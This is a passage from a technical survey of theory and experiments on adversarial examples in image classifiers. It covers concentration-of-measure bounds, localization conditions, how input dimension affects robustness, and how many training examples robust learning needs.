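If images lie on a surface with fewer dimensions than the cube, they have no volume and U is infinite. *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* acknowledges this and suggests adding random noise to every pixel before looking for adversarial examples, which gives the images a positive volume. The theorem then applies, but the noise does little to make its bound useful. Noise of up to 8/255 per pixel guarantees only that U is at most about 16^3072, and with a U that large the bound would be vacuous until ε reached 52, almost the length of the cube's diagonal.

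The paper also uses U to explain why CIFAR-10 is harder to defend than MNIST. When the digits were enlarged to 56 × 56 pixels, so that both datasets had about 3,100 inputs per image, CIFAR-10 classifiers were still much easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. The paper suggests that photographs vary in more complex ways than digits, so their classes are more spread out and have a lower U. This is plausible, but the evidence is indirect because it comes from correlations between neighbouring pixels rather than estimates of U.

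### Measuring concentration on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, tried to calculate the limit for real datasets. They used a more general concentration function, h(α, ε), which is the smallest probability a region can have after it is widened by ε, given that it started with a probability of at least α instead of at least one half. The error region of a classifier with risk α has probability α, so under perturbations of size ε the classifier must fail on at least a share h(α, ε) of inputs.

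Calculating h exactly would require the true distribution of images and a search through every possible region. Mahloujifar and colleagues instead used a sample of images and searched only among simple shapes. For the ℓ∞ norm, each candidate region was everything outside a collection of boxes. They proved that the estimate converges to the true value as the sample and the number of boxes grow together at suitable rates. With a limited number of boxes, the estimate of h tends to be too high because the search may miss a better region with a different shape.

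For CIFAR-10 and changes of up to 8/255 per pixel, the best error region found in 2019 corresponds to a classifier that fails on 18.1% of images under attack. *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under ℓp-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces* (2021) lowered this to 6.3% for the same minimum error rate without an attack. Most of the 6.3% are images that the classifier gets wrong even without an attack, so widening the error region adds very little. The paper concludes that concentration of measure is not an important cause of existing classifiers' vulnerability on these datasets.

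Trained networks are far above this limit. Under the same perturbations, the best CIFAR-10 network that Bartoldson and colleagues trained fails on 26% of images, about four times the limit. The comparison is approximate, because a network with more errors on clean images than the assumed minimum has a higher limit. But ordinary networks fail on nearly every image, which is too far above the limit for this correction to matter.

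A classifier that reaches a low limit may be impossible to learn. The search finds a region where errors would do little damage, and the hypothetical classifier is wrong inside it and right everywhere else. For example, errors in the half-space that Gilmer and colleagues chose on MNIST would do little damage because it lies at one extreme of the data, but no trained network makes all its errors there. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) makes the related objection that the standard concentration function gives an unrealistic limit because it ignores the labels. If errors have to fall on images that are hard to classify, the true limit could be stricter than 6.3%.

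### When a robust classifier can exist

In *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable*, Pal, Sulam and Vidal (2023) asked what properties data must have for a robust classifier to exist. Their answer depends on localization. A class is localized at rate ε if all but a share δ of its probability lies in a set with a volume of at most C·e^(−εd), for some constant C. Pal and colleagues call such a class "concentrated", but this property is almost the opposite of concentration of measure, which is strongest for distributions that are spread out. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues introduced the word "localized" to avoid the confusion.

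The inputs lie in a ball of radius 1, at least ε from its edge. If some classifier fails on at most a share δ of inputs under perturbations of length ε, using the corrupted-instance definition of failure, then at least one class is localized at rate ε.

1. The overall failure rate is an average over the classes, so for at least one class it is no more than δ.
2. Let A be the region where the classifier predicts this class. An input is safe only if every point within ε of it is also in A. So at least 1 − δ of the class lies in the core of A, the part that is ε or more from its boundary.
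3. Widening the core by ε gives a set that still fits inside A. The Brunn–Minkowski inequality gives a lower limit on the volume of a widened set, and it implies that the core has at most (1 − ε)^d of the volume of A. This is less than e^(−εd) of it.

With 3,072 dimensions and ε = 0.01, the core has at most 4 × 10⁻¹⁴ of the volume of A. This restriction on the data is less severe than it sounds, because in high dimensions nearly all of the volume of any region is close to its boundary. Requiring inputs to stay ε away from the edge of the ball already confines them to (1 − ε)^d of the ball's volume. The theorem adds that the class must occupy an equally small share of its own decision region.

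Localization alone does not guarantee robustness, because all the classes could occupy the same small set, so Pal and colleagues also require the classes to be separated. Suppose that each class k has a set S_k that contains all but a share δ of the class's probability, and that at most a share γ of the class lies within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier fails on at most a share δ + γ of inputs under perturbations of length ε.

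The paper constructs this classifier by widening every set S_k by ε and removing from each widened set any part that overlaps with another. What remains of the k-th set gets label k, and everything not yet covered gets label 1. If a point in S_k is more than 2ε from all the other sets, a perturbation of length ε leaves it within ε of S_k and more than ε from the others, so its label is still k. The classifier can therefore fail only on the points counted in the shares δ and γ.

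This second proof depends on the separation between the sets, not their volumes. In the simple case of the two tight clusters 50 units apart described earlier, failures begin only when ε reaches nearly 25. The classes do not have to be completely separate. In another example, each class fills a very thin slab of a cube, and the two slabs cross at right angles. If each side of the cube has length 2, the constructed classifier fails on a fraction of only about 2ε of inputs in any number of dimensions, because few points lie near the crossing.

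Pal and colleagues also constructed a case in which the sphere version of the theorem in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?* places no limit on robustness. One class occupies a small cap, with its points equally likely to be at any distance from the pole up to 0.1. In high dimensions nearly all of a cap's area is at its rim, so the density has to rise to infinity at the pole to keep the distances equally likely. The theorem's limit depends on the peak density and disappears when that is infinite. A flat boundary at the rim is fairly robust to small perturbations, although a move of 0.05 still carries half of this class across it.

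Pal and colleagues infer that natural images are probably localized, because people classify them robustly. Gaziv and colleagues' experiments weaken this argument, but only for perturbations larger than those that fool ordinary networks. Pal and colleagues also point out that people misread some digits, such as a badly written 5 that looks like a 6, but are not easy to fool on others. If the distribution of digits were concentrated, even a small error region would be close to almost every digit.

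### How much volume image classes occupy

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested localization on three sets of colour images: VegSeed, with 15 kinds of vegetable seed; Food-30, with 30 dishes; and ResynthDB, where the task is to tell which of ten AI image generators made a picture. They shrank the images to several sizes and measured the volume of each class with a box. The sides of the box follow the class's principal components, the perpendicular directions in which its images vary most, next most and so on. Each side is just long enough to contain all the class's images. The shrinkage rate is

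λ = −ln(volume of the box)/d.

A rate of 0.80 means the sides have a typical length (geometric mean) of e^(−0.80), or 0.45, compared with 1 for the full cube. A rate of 2.91 means a typical length of 0.05.

| Images | 32 × 32 | 48 × 48 | 64 × 64 | 96 × 96 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VegSeed, average class | 0.80 | 1.34 | 1.82 | 2.91 |
| VegSeed, all classes together | 0.43 | 0.90 | 1.35 | 2.31 |
| Food-30, average class | 0.82 | 1.17 | 1.53 | 2.27 |
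| Food-30, all classes together | 0.65 | 0.96 | 1.26 | 1.86 |
| ResynthDB, average class | 1.28 | 1.66 | 2.02 | 2.70 |
| ResynthDB, all classes together | 1.17 | 1.53 | 1.87 | 2.46 |

Because the rate rises as the number of dimensions grows, the volume shrinks faster than the exponential decrease that a constant rate would give.

At these rates, the cube bound is vacuous for all but very large perturbations. A class that fits in a box with shrinkage rate λ has a peak density U of at least e^(λd). For the average VegSeed class at 32 × 32, this makes the bound vacuous until ε reaches 27.9, while a change of 27.7 is enough to turn any image of that size a uniform grey. At 96 × 96, the bound is vacuous until ε reaches 160, and the cube's diagonal, the largest possible distance between two images, is 166.

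The measurement has serious weaknesses. At 96 × 96 an image has 27,648 pixel values, but VegSeed has only 300 original photographs per class, which can vary in at most 299 independent directions, so the box would have no volume. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues therefore made about 100 altered copies of each photograph, using flips, rotations, crops, filters and JPEG compression, to get at least 30,000 images per class. In most directions, the box's width therefore reflects how these alterations change a photograph, not how seeds differ. The researchers describe the copies as a numerical device and do not claim that they represent the true distribution of the class.

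The number of images also affects the trend, because the shortest sides of the box come out much too short when there are barely more images than dimensions. For 30,000 independent Gaussian samples, this error would raise λ by roughly 0.4 at 96 × 96 but by only 0.03 at 32 × 32. That is a modest part of the increase from 0.80 to 2.91, but the distortion in the real data could be larger because copies of the same photograph are not independent.

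A box around principal components is too large if the images follow a curved surface, because it includes the empty space around that surface. It is too small if new photographs of the class would fall outside it.

The conclusion about the cube bound still holds. In the experiments, successful attacks typically changed an image by a mean squared amount of 10⁻⁴ per pixel or less. For the bound to apply to changes that small, λ would have to be below 0.001, but the lowest rate for any class was 0.66. No plausible correction for the copies or the shape of the box would make up a difference that large.

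The rates are much weaker evidence that a robust classifier exists. Most of the shrinkage is common to all the classes. At 96 × 96, the average VegSeed class has a rate only 0.60 higher than the whole dataset, and for ResynthDB the difference is 0.24. High-resolution images of any kind occupy little volume because neighbouring pixels are similar. If we enlarged every image by replacing each pixel with a block of identical ones, every class would have zero volume and an infinite λ, but the classes would be no easier to tell apart robustly.

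In the theory by Pal and colleagues, localization is also necessary but not sufficient for a robust classifier. Their sufficient condition also requires the classes to be far enough apart, and small boxes can still overlap. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues did not measure separation, which they consider generally intractable to assess for real images.

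## Whether larger inputs make classifiers easier to fool

High-resolution photographs fill so little of the space of possible images that theorems about spread-out data place no useful limit on how robust a classifier of them can be. Networks could still become easier to fool as their inputs grow, because of their design or training. Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, argued for studying these causes. Intuitively, higher resolution should help a classifier, so if it hurts, the problem is probably in the classifier rather than the images.

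### Gradients at the start of training

A network's input gradient gives the rate at which its output changes with each input value. An attacker who can change every pixel by up to a small amount ε can change the output by about ε times the sum of the gradient's absolute entries. For a linear classifier, these entries are the weights, so Goodfellow and colleagues estimated the effect of an attack as εmd, where m is the average absolute weight and d is the number of input values.

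Simon-Gabriel and colleagues pointed out that m itself depends on d. Training usually starts from random weights, and for a neuron with d inputs their variance is proportional to 1/d, which keeps the neuron's output at about the same size however many inputs it has. If the variance is exactly 1/d, the average absolute weight is about 0.8/√d, so the attack changes the output by

ε × (0.8/√d) × d = 0.8ε√d.

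With ε = 0.01, this change in the output is 0.22 for a digit with 784 pixels and 3.1 for a colour photograph of 224 × 224 pixels. If the pixel values have a root mean square of 1, the output is typically about 1 in both cases, so the same change per pixel has a small effect on the digit's output but changes the photograph's by about three times its typical size.

This also limits Tanay and Griffin's objection to the linearity argument, which was that the score w·x grows with input size as fast as the effect of the attack, so their ratio stays the same. That is true when the weights match a pattern in the image, because the products of weights and pixel values then add up. With random weights most of these products cancel, but the attacker can still choose the sign of each pixel change so that all the changes push the score in the same direction.

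Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that the same √d growth holds at the start of training for most standard networks without skip connections, whatever their depth or width. The proof counts the paths from a pixel to the output. Suppose a network has 784 inputs, 100 hidden units and one output. Each pixel has 100 paths to the output, one through each hidden unit. Under a common scheme, the weights have variance 2/784 in the first layer and 2/100 in the second, and about half of the hidden units are switched off for any given image. The average squared derivative for one pixel is then

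100 × (2/784) × (2/100) × ½ = 2/784.

The number of hidden units cancels out, leaving only the number of inputs, d. The 784 squared derivatives add up to 2, and the sum would be the same for any d, so the Euclidean length of the gradient does not grow with the number of inputs. The √d appears only because an attacker who can change every pixel by ε can move the image a Euclidean distance of up to ε√d, which is larger for larger images.

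Layers that average neighbouring values behave differently because their weights are fixed and smaller than the usual random ones. In theory, a network that used only averaging to shrink the image to one value per channel would have no √d growth. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues trained 20 networks of each type on CIFAR-10 and found that averaging layers improved robustness, but by less than the theory predicts. Training had made the gradients in these networks about ten times larger than at the start.

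### Networks with random weights

The distance to the decision boundary depends on both the score and its gradient, which are easy to estimate for a random network. If the score and the length of the gradient are both about 1, a step of length 1 should be enough to change the label. An image with d pixel values whose root mean square is 1 has a length of √d, so the step is about 1/√d of the image's length. This is 3.6% for an MNIST digit and 0.26% for a 224 × 224 colour photograph.

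Several papers proved this estimate, up to constants and sometimes logarithmic factors. *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations* (Daniely and Schacham, 2020) proved it for random networks whose layers become narrower towards the output. *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) showed that an attacker needs only one step along the gradient. *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations* (Montanari and Wu, 2022) extended the result to deeper networks without restricting their width.

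These theorems cover fully connected networks, but most image classifiers are convolutional, meaning they apply the same weights at every position in the image. *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks* (Daniely, 2025) gave the first proof for convolutional networks. It applies an isoperimetric inequality to the randomness of the weights instead of the distribution of images. Each position in the input has c channels, such as the three colours of a pixel, and the proof rotates the list of c values in the same way at every position. Because the first layer's weights have no preferred direction, a random network is as likely to assign a given label to the original image as to any rotated version. In the simplest case, exactly half of the rotations lead to each label. The isoperimetric inequality for rotations then shows that nearly every rotation is close to one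 with the other label.

The perturbation in this proof is at most about 1/√c of the input's length, so the guarantee depends mainly on the number of channels, not the number of pixels. It is useless for photographs, because even with four channels the theorem guarantees nothing for perturbations shorter than the image.

Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, recovered the full 1/√d, where d counts every input value. The core of their argument is short:

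1. With high probability, the score of a given input is at most some constant a in absolute value.
2. The gradient at that input has a length of at least C.
3. Within a distance of 2a/C, the gradient changes by at most C/3, so its length stays above 2C/3.
4. Following the gradient for a distance of 2a/C therefore changes the score by at least (2a/C) × (2C/3) = 4a/3. This is more than a, so the label flips.

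A slightly longer version of the argument shows that one gradient step is enough. The proof assumes a fixed number of layers, smooth activation functions and layers that narrow towards the output. It also requires the number of channels, including input channels, to grow with the logarithm of the number of positions. A photograph always has three colour channels, so the theorem does not strictly cover large photographs either.

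Experiments match the prediction. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd (2020), in *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Random Deep Neural Networks*, attacked random networks with inputs of different dimensions d. The typical Euclidean distance to an adversarial example stayed constant as d grew, so its ratio to the input's Euclidean norm fell as 1/√d.

### What training can change

A network with random weights assigns labels unrelated to an image's content, so these results describe only the start of training. Tanay and Griffin's images, each half noise and half plain black or white, show how far training can move a boundary. Each image has 10,000 pixels and a length of about 41 if the plain half is black or 82 if it is white. A random flat boundary through the origin would typically be less than 1 away from an image, but the trained classifier's boundary was about 35 away.

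Training has much less influence on a classifier's weights in directions along which the training images hardly vary. As with boundary tilting, these weights have little effect on accuracy, so ordinary training does little to remove their random initial values. Larger images may have many more such directions.

### Enlarging images without adding content

Enlarging images without adding information can isolate the effect of dimension. Tanay and Griffin resized the MNIST digits 3 and 7 from 28 × 28 to 200 × 200 pixels, which made the dimension d 51 times larger. They filled in the new pixels by interpolation and added slight noise to both versions. A linear SVM had an error rate of 2.7% at both sizes. Fooling it on 99% of the test digits took a perturbation of length 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. The perturbation grew by a factor of 6.7 and the image width by a factor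 of 7.1, so the change per pixel was nearly the same, and it looked no fainter.

*Are adversarial examples inevitable?* proves an exact version of this result for the best possible classifier. Suppose we enlarge each image by replacing every pixel with a b × b block of identical pixels. Any classifier for the original images can classify the enlarged ones if we first average each block. A perturbation of length bε changes these averages by a length of at most ε, so the new classifier tolerates perturbations b times as long. Conversely, any classifier for the enlarged images can classify the originals if we first enlarge them, which turns a perturbation of length ε into one of length bε. The highest achievable robustness therefore grows by a factor of exactly b, as does the length of the images.

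After ordinary training, networks for enlarged digits were much easier to fool than networks for the originals. After adversarial training, the networks followed the theorem closely, and the perturbation needed to fool them doubled each time the image width doubled. The paper therefore attributes the extra weakness to ordinary training rather than to dimension.

Duplicating a single pixel can create this weakness. Suppose a linear classifier gives the two copies weights of 1 and 1. Weights of 3 and −1 would produce the same score on every enlarged image, because the copies always have equal values. But an attacker can change one copy without the other. If these are the only weights, the two weight vectors have lengths √2 and √10, so the second boundary is 2.2 times closer to every image. This is an extreme form of boundary tilting, in a direction where the data do not vary at all.

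Gradient descent without a weight penalty never corrects this. The two copies always receive the same update, so the difference between their weights stays as it was at random initialization. An SVM does correct it, because it penalises long weight vectors and (1, 1) is the shortest pair that gives this score. That probably helped Tanay and Griffin's classifier keep its relative robustness.

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues ran a similar test on deep networks. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 to 64, 128 and 256 pixels per side by copying pixels, and trained networks with nearly the same structure and the same number of parameters at each size. Accuracy did not depend on image size. The sum of the gradient's absolute entries grew in proportion to √d, as it does at the start of training, so it was about eight times larger for the largest images than for the smallest. If the networks had averaged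 the copied pixels, the sum would not have grown.

Adversarial training weakened this trend and, when strong enough, removed it, at about the strength where accuracy began to fall. The trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability was then the same at every image size, as if the networks had shrunk the images back to their original size before classifying them. Adversarial training had less effect outside the training set. During training, gradients shrank on the training images but grew on test images, and the gap increased with √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that networks partly return to their initial behaviour away from the training points.

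In these tests, the input dimension d rose 16- to 64-fold, yet at every size some trained classifier was about as robust, relative to the norm of the images, as at the smallest size. High dimension alone therefore does not make a classifier fragile, but it does give ordinary training more directions along which it can leave harmful weights unchanged.

Enlarging an image by copying pixels adds no detail, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues also tested about 80,000 ImageNet photographs of 256 × 256 pixels, which they grouped into 12 classes and shrank to several sizes. Vulnerability still increased with size in much the same way. But with adversarial training, networks balanced accuracy and robustness much better on the full-size photographs than on the shrunken ones. The extra detail helped networks classify robustly when the training method encouraged them to do so.

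### Photographs at four resolutions

Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues ran the largest test of this kind, with 192 networks. They used VegSeed, Food-30 and ResynthDB, the sets of seed, food and AI-generated pictures whose volume they had measured. They shrank the original pictures to 64 × 64, 128 × 128, 256 × 256 and 400 × 400 pixels. At each size they trained four network designs, each with ordinary training, with adversarial training, and with two defences that clean up the image first, one by JPEG compression and the other by removing noise.

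For each correctly classified image, they searched for the smallest perturbation that changed the label. They measured its mean squared error (MSE), the squared Euclidean length divided by d, and recorded the MSE within which the attack succeeded on 90% of images. The table gives this value for the most robust network at each size. The Euclidean lengths are calculated from it.

| Images and measure | 64 × 64 | 128 × 128 | 256 × 256 | 400 × 400 |
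|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input dimension, d | 12,288 | 49,152 | 196,608 | 480,000 |
| VegSeed, MSE in millionths | 667 | 100 | 74 | 43 |
| VegSeed, Euclidean length | 2.9 | 2.2 | 3.8 | 4.6 |
| Food-30, MSE in millionths | 315 | 149 | 87 | 57 |
| Food-30, Euclidean length | 2.0 | 2.7 | 4.1 | 5.2 |
| ResynthDB, MSE in millionths | 71 | 38 | 6.5 | 3.3 |
| ResynthDB, Euclidean length | 0.93 | 1.4 | 1.1 | 1.3 |

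The MSE fell about 6-fold on Food-30, 15-fold on VegSeed and 22-fold on ResynthDB from the smallest input size to the largest. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues conclude that adversarial examples become easier to make as the dimension increases, which they call a curse of dimensionality.

On Food-30 the perturbation's Euclidean length grew from 2.0 to 5.2, so by ρ_adv, the measure in the Fawzi bounds, the best network for large images was more robust than the best one for small images. But the perturbation shrank relative to the images, because d rose 39-fold, which makes the images about 6.25 times longer. If pixel values have a root mean square of about 0.5, the perturbation fell from 3.5% of the image's length to 1.5%.

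Relative length is the fairest of these measures for comparing image sizes because it doesn't change when an image and its perturbation are enlarged together. By this measure, robustness fell by a factor of 2.4 on Food-30, 3.9 on VegSeed and 4.7 on ResynthDB. It hardly fell for a linear SVM on resized digits, while the theory predicts a fall by a factor of 6.25 over this range for random networks. Trained networks for photographs are between these two cases.

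The choice of network also matters. The table compares the best network at each size, and on ResynthDB that was an adversarially trained MobileNet at the two smallest sizes, an adversarially trained EfficientNet at 256 × 256, and a network built on CLIP, with JPEG compression, at 400 × 400. A single design can do much worse than the best at each size. The perturbation that fooled the adversarially trained MobileNet shrank from 0.93 to 0.32 between the smallest and largest images, so this network became more fragile even by Euclidean length. On Food-30 an adversarially trained ResNet-50 was best at every size, so the comparison across sizes does not also involve a change of network.

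ResynthDB may be a special case because its task is to identify which AI generator made a picture. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues suggest that dimension matters more when a classifier relies on weak cues. Shrinking a picture may also erase the finest traces of its generator. A network for large images could then learn faint but useful features that are missing from small images, and these would be easy to perturb. Higher resolution would then make the network easier to fool by adding non-robust features, not just dimensions.

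Several features of the experiment make it hard to separate dimension from other causes:

- The MobileNet, EfficientNet and ResNet-50 networks had all learned from ImageNet before their training on the new images. This earlier training may suit some image sizes better than others.
- The CLIP networks resize every image to 224 × 224, so they always receive 150,528 values. The MSE for the undefended CLIP network on Food-30 still fell 6.5-fold. A larger network input can't explain that. The cause could be the extra detail in the photographs or the attacker's greater freedom, since an attacker controls only 12,288 values at the smallest size.
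- The attack finds only an upper estimate of the smallest perturbation, and the researchers tuned its step size. If it came closer to the true minimum at some sizes than at others, this could create or hide part of the trend.
- Adversarial training used up to 200 attack steps with a step size of 0.01. If each step had that Euclidean length, as is common for this attack, no training perturbation could be longer than 2 at any resolution. The training would then have been about six times weaker, relative to the images, at the largest size than at the smallest.

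The last problem does not affect the networks with ordinary training, and they also became more fragile relative to image length. On Food-30, the images became 6.25 times longer, but the perturbation needed to fool an undefended ResNet-50 grew only from 0.41 to 0.91. On ResynthDB, it shrank from 0.29 to 0.16. The trend is therefore probably real for these networks and tasks, though its size is uncertain.

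Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also tested targeted attacks, which must produce one particular wrong label. For images spread over the unit cube, they proved that reaching a region that fills a fraction V of the cube takes an extra distance of at most about √(ln(1/V)/π). For a region with 1% of the volume, this is 1.2 in any dimension. Like the cube theorem it extends, the proof gives no information about classes that occupy very little volume.

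In the experiments, the average MSE for a targeted attack was between 2.2 and 3.9 times that for an untargeted one. On Food-30 the ratio fell steadily from 3.6 to 2.6 as the images grew, but on ResynthDB it fell and then rose to its highest value at 400 × 400. The extra perturbation on Food-30, measured in Euclidean length, increased from about 1.7 to 3.2. Forcing a particular wrong label therefore takes relatively little extra perturbation, but the results do not confirm that the extra distance stays constant.

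Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the overall trend comes from geometry, from the data or from the design of the networks.

### How much of image space a network assigns to a class

Salvatore and colleagues argue that what matters is the dimension of a network's perceptual manifold for a class, rather than the dimension of the input or the data. They define this manifold as the set of all inputs that the network assigns to the class with more than 90% confidence. If the set extends in nearly every direction, they reason, any image will be close to it, so a small perturbation will be enough to reach it.

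To sample the set, they start from an image of random noise and repeatedly adjust it to raise the network's confidence in the class, stopping when the confidence passes 90%. They then measure how many directions the samples vary in, using the participation ratio

(λ₁ + … + λ_d)² / (λ₁² + … + λ_d²),

where the λs are the variances of the samples along their principal components. Three equal variances give a ratio of 3, while variances of 100, 1 and 1 give 1.04, because nearly all the variation is then in one direction.

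The inputs accepted by an ordinary CIFAR-10 network, which AutoAttack can fool on every image, had a participation ratio of about 3,060 out of a possible 3,072. Real photographs of one class had a ratio of about 10, and a second method, based on distances between neighbouring samples, gave about 20. The gap was larger on ImageNet, where photographs of a class had a ratio of about 20 and the inputs accepted by an ordinary ResNet-50 had a ratio of more than 130,000, out of a possible 150,528. Natural images therefore vary in few main directions even when the input is 49 times larger, which leaves many more directions in which training images barely constrain the network.

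Across 18 CIFAR-10 networks, the dimension of the accepted set fell as robust accuracy rose. The most robust networks had a participation ratio of about 250, still far above that of photographs. Samples from most networks looked like noise, but those from a few classes with especially low dimensions looked like recognisable animals. In one robust network, the samples for "deer" had a ratio of 80 and looked like deer. Accepted sets with lower dimensions were also farther from both noise images and real photographs. ImageNet networks showed the same trends.

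Salvatore and colleagues conclude that the high dimension of these sets causes adversarial examples. The correlation does not prove this, partly because of how they took the samples. A fragile network becomes confident in the chosen class after only a tiny change to a noise image, so the samples remain almost pure noise, which varies equally in every direction. A million unaltered noise images would give a participation ratio of about 3,063 for CIFAR-10 and about 131,000 for ImageNet, almost exactly the values for the ordinary networks. The high dimension could therefore result from fragility and the starting points, rather than cause the fragility.

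The fixed confidence threshold could also strengthen the correlation. Ordinary networks are often at least 95% confident on test images they classify correctly, while robust networks are only 60% to 70% confident. An image therefore has to be more extreme to reach 90% confidence on a robust network, and such images may be farther from the starting noise and less varied. Adversarial training changes both confidence and robustness, so it could produce the correlation even if dimension had no effect of its own.

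Comparing these sets with photographs also exaggerates the difference between networks and people. People confidently recognise a cat in many images that no camera would produce, such as a photograph with slight noise added to every pixel. By the definition applied to the network, these images belong to the human concept of a cat too, so the human set extends a little way in every direction. Its dimension is therefore not 20, though the set is probably still much smaller than an ordinary network's.

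How close a set is to other images depends on its size and position as well as its dimension. A ball of radius 0.1 around a single photograph extends equally in all 3,072 directions, but it is far from almost every other photograph. In a simplified model, Salvatore and colleagues replaced the set with a randomly placed ellipsoid and calculated its average squared distance from a random image. This fell from about 500 for a low-dimensional ellipsoid to about 50 for one with all 3,072 dimensions. A squared distance of 50 is a distance of about 7, whereas a change of 8/255 per pixel has a length of at most 1.7. The model shows how extra dimensions can bring a set closer, but it does not explain why ordinary networks fail at distances as short as 1.7.

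None of the 18 networks was trained to reduce this dimension. A stronger test would lower it directly, without adversarial training, and measure whether robustness improved.

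## How robustness depends on the number of training examples

A classifier could also be fragile because it learned from too few examples. We can't use the Fawzi bounds to determine whether more examples would help, because none of the bounds includes the sample size. They depend only on the data distribution and on properties of the trained classifier, such as its risk.

*Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data* (Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) objected to the NeurIPS paper, arguing that the best networks of the time failed because they could not generalise from a limited sample. After adversarial training on CIFAR-10, a wide residual network correctly classified nearly all its training images under attack, but only 47% of the test images, compared with 87% of clean test images. On MNIST, by contrast, accuracy under attack was about 90% on test digits and only slightly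 higher on training digits.

This gap between training and test images appears only after adversarial training. Szegedy and colleagues found that an ordinary network also fails on altered copies of its own training images, so a shortage of examples can't be the main reason for its weakness.

### Two Gaussian classes

Schmidt and colleagues used a simple model to prove that robustness can require far more examples than accuracy does. The two classes are Gaussian clouds in d dimensions, centred at θ and −θ, where θ is a vector of length √d. Each coordinate varies independently with standard deviation σ, which is at most a small constant times d^(1/4). The attacker can change each coordinate by up to ε.

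For example, suppose d is 10,000, σ is 6, and every entry of θ is 1 or −1. A single coordinate gives little information about the class, because the two centres differ by only 2 in that coordinate and the noise is three times as large. Suppose also that a linear classifier's weight vector is one training example multiplied by its label (1 or −1). Only about 57% of the weights have the right sign. But the score adds up 10,000 slightly informative terms whose errors largely cancel, so the classifier mislabels only about 0.3% of new inputs.

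The errors don't cancel under attack, because the attacker can exploit every weight, including the wrong ones. Averaging more examples helps by shrinking the noise in each weight from σ to σ/√n. The average distance from an input to the boundary, on the correct side, is then about

√d / √(1 + σ²/n).

An attack that changes every coordinate by ε moves the input about 0.8ε√d towards the boundary when the weights are mostly noise, and never more than ε√d. The table gives the results for ε = 0.5, which is a quarter of the distance between the two centres in each coordinate.

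| Training examples | Average distance to the boundary | Error on clean inputs | Error under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16 | 0.3% | over 99.9% |
| 4 | 32 | under 0.001% | 92% |
| 9 | 45 | under 0.001% | 22% |
| 16 | 55 | under 0.001% | 0.6% |

Half the distance between the class means is 100 in every row, so the linear Fawzi limit stays the same while the learned classifier gets closer to it.

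The growth of the requirement with √d also follows from the formula. When n is small compared with σ², the average distance is about √d·√n/σ. It exceeds the effect of the attack only if n is larger than roughly ε²σ². Since σ² can be as large as a constant times √d, n may have to be on the order of ε²√d. Accuracy depends on the average distance divided by σ. For one example, this ratio is about √d/σ², which stays constant as d grows if σ is proportional to d^(1/4), so one example remains enough for accuracy.

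Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no other learning method can do much better. In their proof, they drew θ at random so that the learner could not know it in advance.

1. The best estimate of θ from n examples is their average, after multiplying each by its label, shrunk towards zero by a factor of n/(n + σ²). Call this estimate μ.
2. For anyone who has seen only these examples, new inputs from the two classes follow Gaussian distributions with centres at μ and −μ and the same spread.
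3. An attacker subtracts μ from each input of the first class and adds it to each input of the second. The two distributions are now identical, so any classifier gets half of the inputs wrong on average.
4. The attack is within the limit if no entry of μ is larger than ε. A typical entry has size √(n/(n + σ²)), and the largest of d entries is about √(2 ln d) times as big.

The attack therefore succeeds if n is below a constant times ε²√d/ln d. Apart from the logarithm, this matches the number of examples that averaging requires. The attack uses one perturbation per class and works against every learning method, so this model also has adversarial examples that transfer between classifiers.

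The theorem describes how the number of examples needed grows with dimension, but its bound can be weak at a given dimension. With 10,000 coordinates and ε = 0.5, it doesn't rule out robust learning from a single example, although averaging takes about 16. The result also depends on the noise, since one example would be enough for both accuracy and robustness if σ were 1 instead of 6. Schmidt and colleagues acknowledge that real images may have less noise than their model, and that a learner with good prior knowledge of θ could need fewer examples.

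### Black-and-white pixels and learning curves

The need for more examples can disappear when the data have a different form. In a second model, every coordinate is 1 or −1 and matches the template for its class with probability ½ + τ, where τ is proportional to d^(−1/4). One example is again enough for accuracy. A linear classifier needs on the order of √d examples, up to logarithmic factors, to resist changes about as large as τ, and no number of examples makes it reliable against changes above 3τ. But if the classifier first rounds each coordinate to 1 or −1, it undoes every change smaller than 1, so one example is enough for robustness too. Such a nonlinear step doesn't help in the Gaussian model, where a linear classifier is already as robust as any other.

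Schmidt and colleagues then trained networks on subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. For each subset size and attack strength, they plotted the best accuracy from any of their training settings. On all three datasets, reaching a given accuracy under attack took many more training images than reaching it on clean images. SVHN has more than 600,000 training images, enough to show that accuracy on clean images levelled off well before robust accuracy did. Adding a rounding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robust accuracy on MNIST but made no clear difference on CIFAR-10, whose pixels, unlike MNIST's, are not close to black or white.

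These curves support the theory's main prediction, but they measure how many images a few convolutional networks needed with one training method. A better method might learn from fewer images.

### Examples without labels

In 2019 several groups showed that most of the extra examples don't need labels. Zhai, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Just Requires More Unlabeled Data*, reasoned that a classifier fails under attack only if the attack changes its answer or its answer was already wrong. The robust error is then at most the probability of a changed answer plus the ordinary error. Only the ordinary error depends on the true labels, so unlabelled images are enough to estimate and reduce the probability of a changed answer.

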